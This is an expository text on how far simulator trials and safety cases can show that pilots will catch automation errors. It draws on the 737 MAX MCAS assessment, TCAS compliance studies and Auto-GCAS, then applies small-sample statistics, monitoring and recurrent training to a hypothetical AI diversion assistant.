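In the experiments so far, researchers could compare expected and unexpected behaviour because they controlled both. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer's expectations can be compared with what happened on real flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those expectations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

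The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the main wing met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

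Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls
- doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength
- they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column
- they would follow the procedures they had memorised

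If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser, switch off the electric trim and turn the trim wheel by hand.

On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determines how stringent a system's safety requirements are, so an optimistic view of the pilots affected the design of the aircraft.

Pilots assessed the hazard in an engineering simulator. Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the real flights, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS and also triggered several warnings.

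| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator sessions | The two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before the first |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted nose-down trim | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier forces on the control column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which warns of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight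 recorder showed electric trim inputs again, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cut-off position. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. Their captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

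This crew proved that pilots could recover from the failure, but that does not validate the original assessment. Boeing had assumed an immediate and correct response, and the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from that assumption.

### Errors of assumption and errors of testing

Boeing wrongly believed that pilots would quickly identify unwanted trim. It also made an error in testing this belief, because its simulator sessions had little else going on to confuse the pilots and so could not have shown that the belief was wrong.

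Correcting one error doesn't necessarily correct the other. Boeing could have simulated every alert and still got a misleading result if the pilots in the simulator knew that the stabiliser was about to move. It could also have made less optimistic assumptions about pilots without running a new test, and designed MCAS so that a single faulty sensor couldn't activate it.

The NTSB's evidence is strongest on what the assessment left out, and weaker on how much the alerts it omitted mattered, because there was no comparable flight on which MCAS activated without them. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the crews' actions. Other research supports the idea that competing alerts narrow attention and delay the right response. French investigators of the 2009 Air France 447 accident had also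 concluded that a succession of failure messages had kept the crew from diagnosing the problem quickly.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three concern existing assessments. Boeing should reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unwanted control movements, taking all possible alerts into account. Makers of other large airliners certified in the United States should do the same, and the FAA should tell foreign authorities about the problem. Two more ask the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its rules. The last two call for standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first and a requirement to install them.

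The request for new methods addresses a gap that was known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods had probably appeared since then, but it did not name one that could estimate that probability.

These accidents also prompted the calls for more representative pilots that led to GAMA's guidance on selecting them. The NTSB's seven recommendations cover alerts and methods but not who should fly the tests. Tests need both representative pilots and realistic scenarios, because an airline crew can do as well as a test pilot when the scenario is oversimplified, and a test pilot may cope with a realistic scenario better than an airline crew would.

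Testers have to start from a cause and work out all the effects it would have in the cockpit. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty reading produced several effects at once, so a list of unrelated failures would not have reproduced the accident flights. The term "combined failures" is therefore slightly misleading for such tests.

For the diversion assistant, the cause might be a lost data link. The weather reports for both Salzburg and Munich would then go out of date, as would the list of closed runways, and messages from the airline might stop too. A mock-up that changes only Salzburg's weather leaves everything else working normally, which could make the error either easier or harder for the crew to spot. Testers won't know which until they simulate the lost link.

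### Following collision-avoidance advice

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a closer match for the assistant because it advises the pilots and leaves them to act. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots are supposed to follow it promptly, and radar can show whether they did.

In an early simulation, pilots always manoeuvred in the right direction and started within the five seconds allowed in 58 of 59 cases. Compliance looks much worse in service. EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar data from core European airspace. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers from their international federations, pilots followed only 38 per cent of the advisories correctly over 12 months and manoeuvred in the opposite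 direction in 34 per cent of cases.

The figures of 98 per cent in a simulator and 38 per cent in service measure different things, so they do not show that compliance falls in service.

| Evidence | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early simulation | Starting the manoeuvre within five seconds | 58 of 59 cases |
| EUROCONTROL radar study | Climbing or descending at the required rate, within a margin of error | 38 per cent followed, 34 per cent opposite |
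| EUROCONTROL survey with airlines' association IATA | Pilots' own accounts | 15 per cent not followed, 6 per cent opposite |

Analysts in the radar study classed pilots' responses as correct, too weak, opposite or excessive, according to the slides *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). A pilot who began to climb at once but too gently would pass by the simulation's measure but fail by the radar study's. The simulation's headline result also leaves out that pilots changed altitude by an average of 852 feet when 652 would have been enough, and that in 9 of 19 cases they changed altitude after an advisory that didn't require it.

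The results also depend on when the response is measured. An aircraft that is descending when TCAS tells it to climb needs a few seconds to reverse, so an early reading may class a slow response as an opposite one. When the analysts looked again 12 seconds after the advisory, compliance was markedly better, but pilots still did not fly almost a third of the advisories correctly, and excessive responses had doubled. The problem in service is therefore real, but much smaller than it appears from the 38 per cent.

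Pilots' own accounts are even more favourable. In the survey described in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15 per cent of advisories. Some may have forgotten or played down their mistakes. Others may have thought they had followed the advice when their climb was too slow. Testers would have the same difficulty if they asked crews whether they usually check the assistant's weather data, because a pilot might count a glance at the display as a check when the tester would not.

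*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not look into pilots' reasons. The survey did, and the main reason, given for 45 per cent of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Many advisories also come during normal, safe flying. In one set of US radar data, about half occurred when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Repeated advisories of this kind could lead to disuse.

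Ignoring an advisory is still risky, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. But the pilot has evidence that seems to contradict the advice, and a simple simulator exercise may leave that evidence out. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) came closer to service conditions in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. They put airline pilots in busy simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, with an air traffic controller directing them, and urged them to use their best judgement. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that training in such a setting made pilots more likely to comply when TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting information.

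*TCAS RA Survey* provides the clearest link between simulator practice and behaviour in service. It found that pilots whose instructors didn't warn them that an advisory was coming tended to react better to real ones. This fits the experiments on surprise. The unannounced training may not have caused the difference, since airlines that train this way may also train better in other respects.

Crews have seconds to respond to a TCAS alert and normally should not stop to debate it, but they have minutes to question the diversion assistant's recommendation of Salzburg and should use them. A pilot who learned from TCAS to obey automation promptly could carry that habit over to the assistant. A trial could test for this by showing half the crews a recommendation styled like an urgent alert and the rest an ordinary message.

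### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) goes further than TCAS by taking control of the aircraft. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system pulls the aircraft up. Compliance therefore matters less than whether pilots leave the system switched on.

Two kinds of event in service give pilots a reason to change their minds about a system that takes control to prevent a crash. In a nuisance activation, the system takes over when the pilot already has the situation under control, which interrupts the flight and can itself be dangerous. In a save, the system recovers an aircraft that would otherwise have crashed. This is strong evidence of its value, and other pilots will hear about it. Test flights can show whether the system interferes with deliberate low flying, but they are less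 informative about saves, because a test pilot who dives at the ground on purpose is neither unconscious nor disoriented.

Pilots could reasonably trust the system more after a save, but only to do what it did in that case. One save doesn't show how often the system will interrupt low-level flights. To judge whether pilots' trust is well calibrated, researchers would need to compare it with the system's record of both saves and interruptions, including activations that pilots considered unnecessary.

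The diversion assistant is less likely to produce such clear evidence, because crews seldom learn how the other airport would have turned out. Pilots could therefore judge it mainly by its convenience.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Most of the experimental evidence compares one simulator session with another. It shows that pilots do worse when an event is unexpected or unfamiliar, so an announced test probably overstates how well they will do in service, but it doesn't show by how much. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, considered a formal statistical synthesis of the research impossible. Testers therefore have no general factor for reducing a simulator score to predict behaviour in flight.

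The error could also go the other way, because pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die and may accept a risk they would avoid with passengers on board. In the stall experiment, the surprise didn't significantly raise the pilots' reported anxiety, and Landman and colleagues couldn't rule out that the greater stress of a real emergency would make performance much worse. A diversion allows more time to think, so real danger might instead make a crew check the weather more carefully.

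The most direct comparison would put the same pilots through the same event in a simulator and in flight. This can't be done safely with dangerous events, but it can be done with the ordinary behaviour that safety depends on. If the manufacturer claims that crews check Salzburg's weather with the controller before accepting a recommendation, testers can record how often crews do this in the trial, and the airline can record how often they do it on real diversions. The recommendations that followed the TCAS survey include using flight data more actively to monitor pilots' responses and give them feedback.

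Trial and service records are comparable only if both use the same definition of a call made in time. For example, a call made before the aircraft turns should not count the same as one made during the descent. If 18 of 20 crews call in time in the trial but only 60 of 150 do so in service, the manufacturer can no longer rely on the call as a safeguard, even if every flight landed safely.

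## What a small trial can show about rare events and long use

A certification trial of the diversion assistant would probably involve three to five crews and last a few days. That is often enough to find a serious design problem, but too little to estimate how often crews will miss a wrong recommendation in service or to learn how they will treat the assistant after a year of good advice.

### The chance of finding a problem

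Suppose the display shows the age of the weather report in a corner where some crews overlook it. If a share *p* of all crews would overlook it, a randomly chosen crew notices it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* crews all notice it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one crew overlooks it, so that testers can see the problem, is therefore:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

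| Share of crews affected | Chance with three crews | With five crews | With 20 crews | Crews needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 88 per cent | 97 per cent | Over 99 per cent | 5 |
| 30 per cent | 66 per cent | 83 per cent | Over 99 per cent | 9 |
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent | 41 per cent | 88 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent | 18 per cent | 299 |

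GAMA recommends more than three crews for designs that are especially novel, complex or integrated with other systems. Even a trial with five crews, which will nearly always reveal a problem that affects half of all crews, will probably not reveal one that affects a tenth.

Repeated evaluations help more. A developer who runs three rounds with five new crews each has a 79 per cent chance of seeing the same problem at least once, if it is present in every round.

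A developer needs to see a problem only once to fix it. If one crew reads "14:20" beside Salzburg as the arrival time when it is the time of the weather report, the developer knows what to change, whether 2 or 40 per cent of crews would make the same mistake.

### What a trial without failures supports

Now suppose that every crew notices the old report and rejects Salzburg. Some crews in service may still miss it, and testers can calculate how large that share could plausibly be. The usual method is to find the miss rate at which a perfect result would occur only one time in 20:

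(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no crew in a trial experiences the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the proportion of crews who would is about 45 per cent for a trial of five crews and 14 per cent for 20. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 crews. For larger samples, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation, where *n* is the number of crews.

The bound of 45 per cent is an upper limit on the share of crews who would miss the error, not a prediction of that share. A tester who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would estimate about 14 per cent after five successes, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 39 per cent. Good results with a nearly identical display would justify a lower estimate. But five crews alone can't show that the miss rate is near 1 per cent.

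A single failure makes the bound much higher. If one crew misses the error, the bound rises to 66 per cent in a trial of five crews and to 22 per cent in a trial of 20. A trial with one failure would need 473 crews to support a bound of 1 per cent.

### A claim of a hundredfold reduction

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice once per 100,000 flight hours, or ten times per million. Its developer argues that pilots will catch 99 in 100 of these errors, leaving 0.1 uncaught errors per million hours. As evidence, the developer presents a trial in which five crews all caught a planted error.

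The trial results are consistent with crews missing up to 45 per cent of errors, so they support a limit of at most about 4.5 uncaught errors per million hours. This is roughly a halving of the risk, not a hundredfold reduction. The table shows how many crews would have to catch the error, with no misses, to support stricter limits.

| Highest acceptable rate of uncaught errors | Highest acceptable miss rate | Crews needed, with no misses |
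|---|---|---|
| 5 per million hours | 50 per cent | 5 |
| 1 per million hours | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 0.1 per million hours | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.001 per million hours | 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

The last row corresponds to one event in a billion flight hours, the order of magnitude given for catastrophic failures in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on assessing the safety of aircraft systems. The figure dates back to Concorde. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, and divided that tenth among an assumed 100 catastrophic failures. If an assistant errs once in 100,000 hours, no simulator trial could show that pilots make up most of the difference between that rate and this standard.

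Even the modest bound of 4.5 depends on the crews being independent and resembling those who will use the assistant. A crew that has heard about the storm from an earlier participant isn't independent. Testing five alert volunteers from one well-run airline reveals little about tired crews elsewhere.

The planted error must be representative too. Suppose old weather data cause half of the dangerous recommendations and unlisted runway closures cause the rest. If a trial used only old weather data, the bound would have to allow for crews missing every closure. It would then be 5 × 0.45 + 5 × 1, or about 7.3 uncaught errors per million hours.

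Finally, the miss rate has to be measured in the conditions where the assistant tends to be wrong. If nearly all its errors happen around moving storms, and crews miss 40 per cent of errors then but 10 per cent on quiet days, 40 per cent is the figure to use.

### The case for small trials

A human-factors specialist could fairly object that small trials shouldn't be judged by this arithmetic, because their purpose is to expose design faults while there is still time to correct them. EASA accepts that nobody can reliably predict the probability of crew error, and it does not consider it feasible to set criteria for how often errors may occur in an assessment.

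According to the same guidance, a trial without errors may mean only that the scenarios were too simple, incomplete or unrepresentative. Errors may mean that the design, procedures or training need to change, but they may also mean that the scenarios were unrealistically hard or the crews poorly trained. In either case, testers have to investigate what happened, not just count successes.

Other industries do estimate the probability of human error. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* offers guidance on producing credible estimates, based on four decades of experience with established methods, but cautions that applying these methods takes considerable expertise. EASA allows such estimates in aviation if the applicant shows that the chosen method is valid. That would be hard for a new AI assistant, because nobody yet has a record of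 how often pilots miss its mistakes.

I think small trials can be justified as a way to find faults, but that justification limits how a manufacturer can use the results. A manufacturer that tests only five crews on those grounds can't then cite their success as proof that pilots will catch nearly every error.

### What a safety case can claim from pilot oversight

A safety case is the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It often relies on the crew. EASA, quoted by FlightGlobal, explained that manufacturers may count on crew action to reduce the consequences of a failure, and that whether this action works directly affects how severely the failure is classified, as with the 737 MAX.

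The FAA allows credit for crew action if an evaluation shows that pilots can deal with the failure without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. Analysts can include this credit in numerical assessments, even though the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. An analyst who gives full credit is in effect assuming that pilots never miss the failure, which no trial could support.

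Evaluators of the diversion assistant could defensibly claim that trained crews have the information, time and controls they need to notice an old weather report and choose another airport, and that repeated trials found no unresolved problem that would stop them. They would need far more evidence to claim that crews will catch 99 per cent of wrong recommendations.

The safety case should also cover what happens if the crew misses the error. Under FAA guidance, applicants should consider the effects of crews failing to act or acting late. Applicants who can't validate an important assumption should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion holds anyway. Uncertainty about the miss rate hardly matters if a missed error only adds two minutes of flying, but the assistant needs another safeguard if the error takes the aircraft into a thunderstorm among mountains.

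The FAA says crew action should not replace appropriate design. In its guidance on hidden failures, it also prefers reliable automatic monitoring to periodic checks by the crew. The same reasoning applies to old weather reports. Software can compare the report's time with the clock every minute and stop recommending Salzburg once the report is too old, so there is little reason to leave this check entirely to a busy first officer.

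Improving the assistant can also be an easier way to lower the bound than testing more crews. If its dangerous advice becomes ten times rarer, five successful crews support a bound of 0.45 uncaught errors per million hours. With the original assistant, the developer would need 65 successful crews to support the same bound. The developer would still have to prove that the errors had become rarer, but could do much of that by running the model on recorded weather without any pilots.

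A safeguard also has to be independent of the error it is meant to catch. For example, a call to a controller with current weather can reveal a data link error that a second page fed by the same link would repeat.

### Months of correct advice

If an assistant gives dangerous advice once per 100,000 hours, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours with it has about an 18 per cent chance of ever receiving such advice. Most pilots would therefore go through a whole career without seeing the failure they are supposed to catch.

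Suppose an assistant makes ten errors per million hours, and crews miss 10 per cent of them when the assistant is new and 40 per cent after a year. Uncaught errors would rise from one to four per million hours even though the software had not changed. In a trial with five crews, the chance that all five would catch a planted error would be 59 per cent if they were new to the assistant, but only 8 per cent if they had used it for a year. A developer who tested only new users would not see this change.

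There is little direct evidence on how pilots' trust changes over long periods of use. Wang and colleagues reviewed flights spanning three years, but the participants rated their trust only afterwards, so the study can't show how fast trust grew. The researchers thought that experience with ordinary autopilots had probably raised participants' trust, and perhaps their expectations, before the first flight.

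A better model is a field study of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announces a plan to follow operational pilots for four years and document how their trust develops, along with their concerns and experiences, but it reports no findings. A similar study of the diversion assistant could survey crews every few months, but it should also record how often they check the weather, because trust ratings are a weak guide to reliance.

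Such a study would have to track changes to the system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the Air Force began installing the collision avoidance system across its F-16 fleet in 2013, and a test squadron later continued to test fixes for problems found in the field. If pilots' trust rises after three years, they may have become used to the system, or engineers may have removed something that annoyed them.

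### Lost skills and workarounds

Pilots who rarely do a task by hand may become worse at it. With the diversion assistant, the skill most at risk is comparing airports under pressure, which crews would need when the assistant fails. A trial held just before the assistant is introduced tests pilots who learned to compare airports without help, but ten years later some captains may never have had to do so.

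The available evidence on training is mostly about attitudes. Bender (2025) interviewed four flight instructors and seven trainee pilots about automation. The instructors understood the risk of over-reliance and emphasised manual flying at the instrument-rating stage. This suggests that instructors take the problem seriously, but interviews can't measure whether their students keep the skill. An airline could measure it by having crews handle a diversion without the assistant, once before introducing it and again every year, and comparing their choices and decision times.

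Regular users also find shortcuts. EASA warns that if protections against error become a nuisance in daily operation, crews may find well-intentioned and inventive ways around them. Suppose the assistant requires pilots to tick "weather confirmed" before it enters a route. In a trial, crews would probably call the controller and then tick the box. After six months, some may tick it first and call when they have time, or not at all, but the record would still show a confirmation for every flight.

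Crews might also use the assistant in ways its designers never planned, such as comparing fuel figures on ordinary flights. That could be harmless, or it could lead pilots to trust a number meant only for ranking airports.

### When the system changes

An update can make an old trial obsolete even if it improves the assistant. Which results remain useful depends on what has changed.

| Change | What earlier trials still show | What to test again |
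|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, same display | Whether crews can find and read the information | Whether they catch the new model's mistakes |
| New layout, same model | What kinds of mistakes the model makes | Whether crews still notice the report's age |
| Live weather in place of periodic reports | How crews use the runway and fuel information | Whether they notice when the live connection fails |
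| Assistant enters the route itself | How crews compare the recommended airports | Whether both pilots agree before the route becomes active |

For a change to an approved aircraft, EASA limits the human-factors analysis to the affected items and how they fit in with the rest of the flight deck. Retraining the model can change its mistakes even if the developer can argue that the display is unaffected. The developer should therefore compare the old and new models' mistakes on the same cases, and repeat the pilot trial if the new mistakes are harder to recognise.

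For any modification, the FAA calls for at least an evaluation of how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result can be a simple statement that the old evidence still applies, or a finding that new evidence is needed. Anyone who says the old evidence still applies to a retrained model would need to explain why pilots can still catch the model's errors.

Frequent updates also make it harder to build up a large sample. If a developer tests ten successive versions with five crews each and no crew misses an error, the 50 results together give an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the miss rate. But combining the results is valid only if the updates didn't affect what crews had to notice. If they did, only the five results for the current version are relevant, and the upper bound is still 45 per cent.

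### Larger samples and staged introduction

The most obvious remedy is to test more crews. Twenty would be much better than five for finding problems, and a developer could test that many by running shorter scenarios at several training centres. Testing 300 would be expensive and would still have limited value if the crews came from only a few airlines.

Suppose a trial includes 100 crews from each of three airlines, and crews from the same airline are slightly alike, with a similarity *ρ* of 0.05. The correction for repeated decisions by one pilot also applies here, and dividing 300 by 1 + 99 × 0.05 gives the equivalent of about 50 independent crews. Ten crews from each of 30 airlines would be equivalent to about 207. Adding airlines can therefore help more than adding crews from the same ones, especially because airlines differ in when they expect crews to call the controller.

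A staged introduction, which starts with a few aircraft or a limited function, is a good way to discover distracting messages, workarounds and conflicts with an airline's procedures, but it can't measure rare dangerous errors. Ten aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year would accumulate 35,000 hours in a year, and there would be a 70 per cent chance that the assistant gave no dangerous advice during those hours. An airline that then expanded the programme because nothing had gone wrong would be relying on very weak evidence.

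The airline could learn more by limiting the assistant's influence at first, for example by having crews choose an airport before seeing the recommendation. Analysts could then see where the assistant and experienced pilots disagree, and later use the actual weather to check which choice was right.

### Planted errors in recurrent training

An airline could plant an occasional wrong AI recommendation in its pilots' recurrent simulator training. Pilots would experience a failure that most would never meet in service, and the airline would get much larger samples than certification does. If 50 of 500 crews missed the error, the airline could estimate the miss rate at 10 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 13 per cent.

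The estimate would apply to pilots in a simulator who know that instructors plant errors. They would also tell their colleagues about the planted error, so the airline would have to keep changing the airport, cause and timing.

These sessions would be most useful if pilots could fail them without harming their careers. Otherwise pilots would have a strong reason to check everything in the simulator, and researchers would learn little about how they behave on an ordinary flight. A separate session without the assistant could test whether crews can still compare airports themselves.

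### Monitoring the assistant in service

EASA's *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023), a certification memorandum proposed that June, would have manufacturers check whether pilots' behaviour in reported events departed from what the manufacturers had assumed during certification. They would then look for causes in the design, procedures and training, and assess whether the event could lead to an unsafe condition. If it could, they would have to report it to EASA, which could make corrections mandatory.

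The proposal covers events in airlines' simulator training as well as flights, and lists flight-data monitoring among its sources. Under this approach, a crew that accepted Salzburg without confirming the weather would have departed from the assumption even if it landed safely. But the analysis begins with a report, which is a weakness because a crew that lands in good weather after skipping the call has little reason to report anything and may not realise that it skipped a safeguard.

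A service record with no reported errors is therefore weak evidence. EASA doesn't accept the absence of in-service events as proof of compliance with its human-factors rule. Even with perfect reporting, a million flight hours without an uncaught error would support an upper bound of about three such errors per million hours. Supporting the developer's figure of 0.1 per million would take 30 million hours without one, and an update could change the assistant long before then.

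Airlines can learn faster by monitoring the checks that are supposed to prevent errors. Flight data can show when an aircraft turned towards Salzburg, but not what the assistant recommended or what the pilots had looked at. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, includes a recording objective, EXP-09, that could help fill this gap, in its part on explaining an AI system's behaviour after operations. For the diversion assistant, useful records would include the software version, the recommendation, the age of each input, the pages the crew opened and the airport they chose. Airlines would still need radio recordings or a short crew report to find out whether anyone called the controller.

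The airline and manufacturer should agree in advance on what result would lead to action. Suppose the safety case relies on 90 per cent of crews confirming the weather before turning, and the airline investigates if crews do so in fewer than 80 of 100 diversions. If the true share is 90 per cent, a false alarm would occur only about once in a thousand reviews. If it has fallen to 70 per cent, the review would detect the drop 98 per cent of the time. A single airline could take a long time to collect 100 diversions, so several airlines might have to pool their records, with separate results for each airline and software version.
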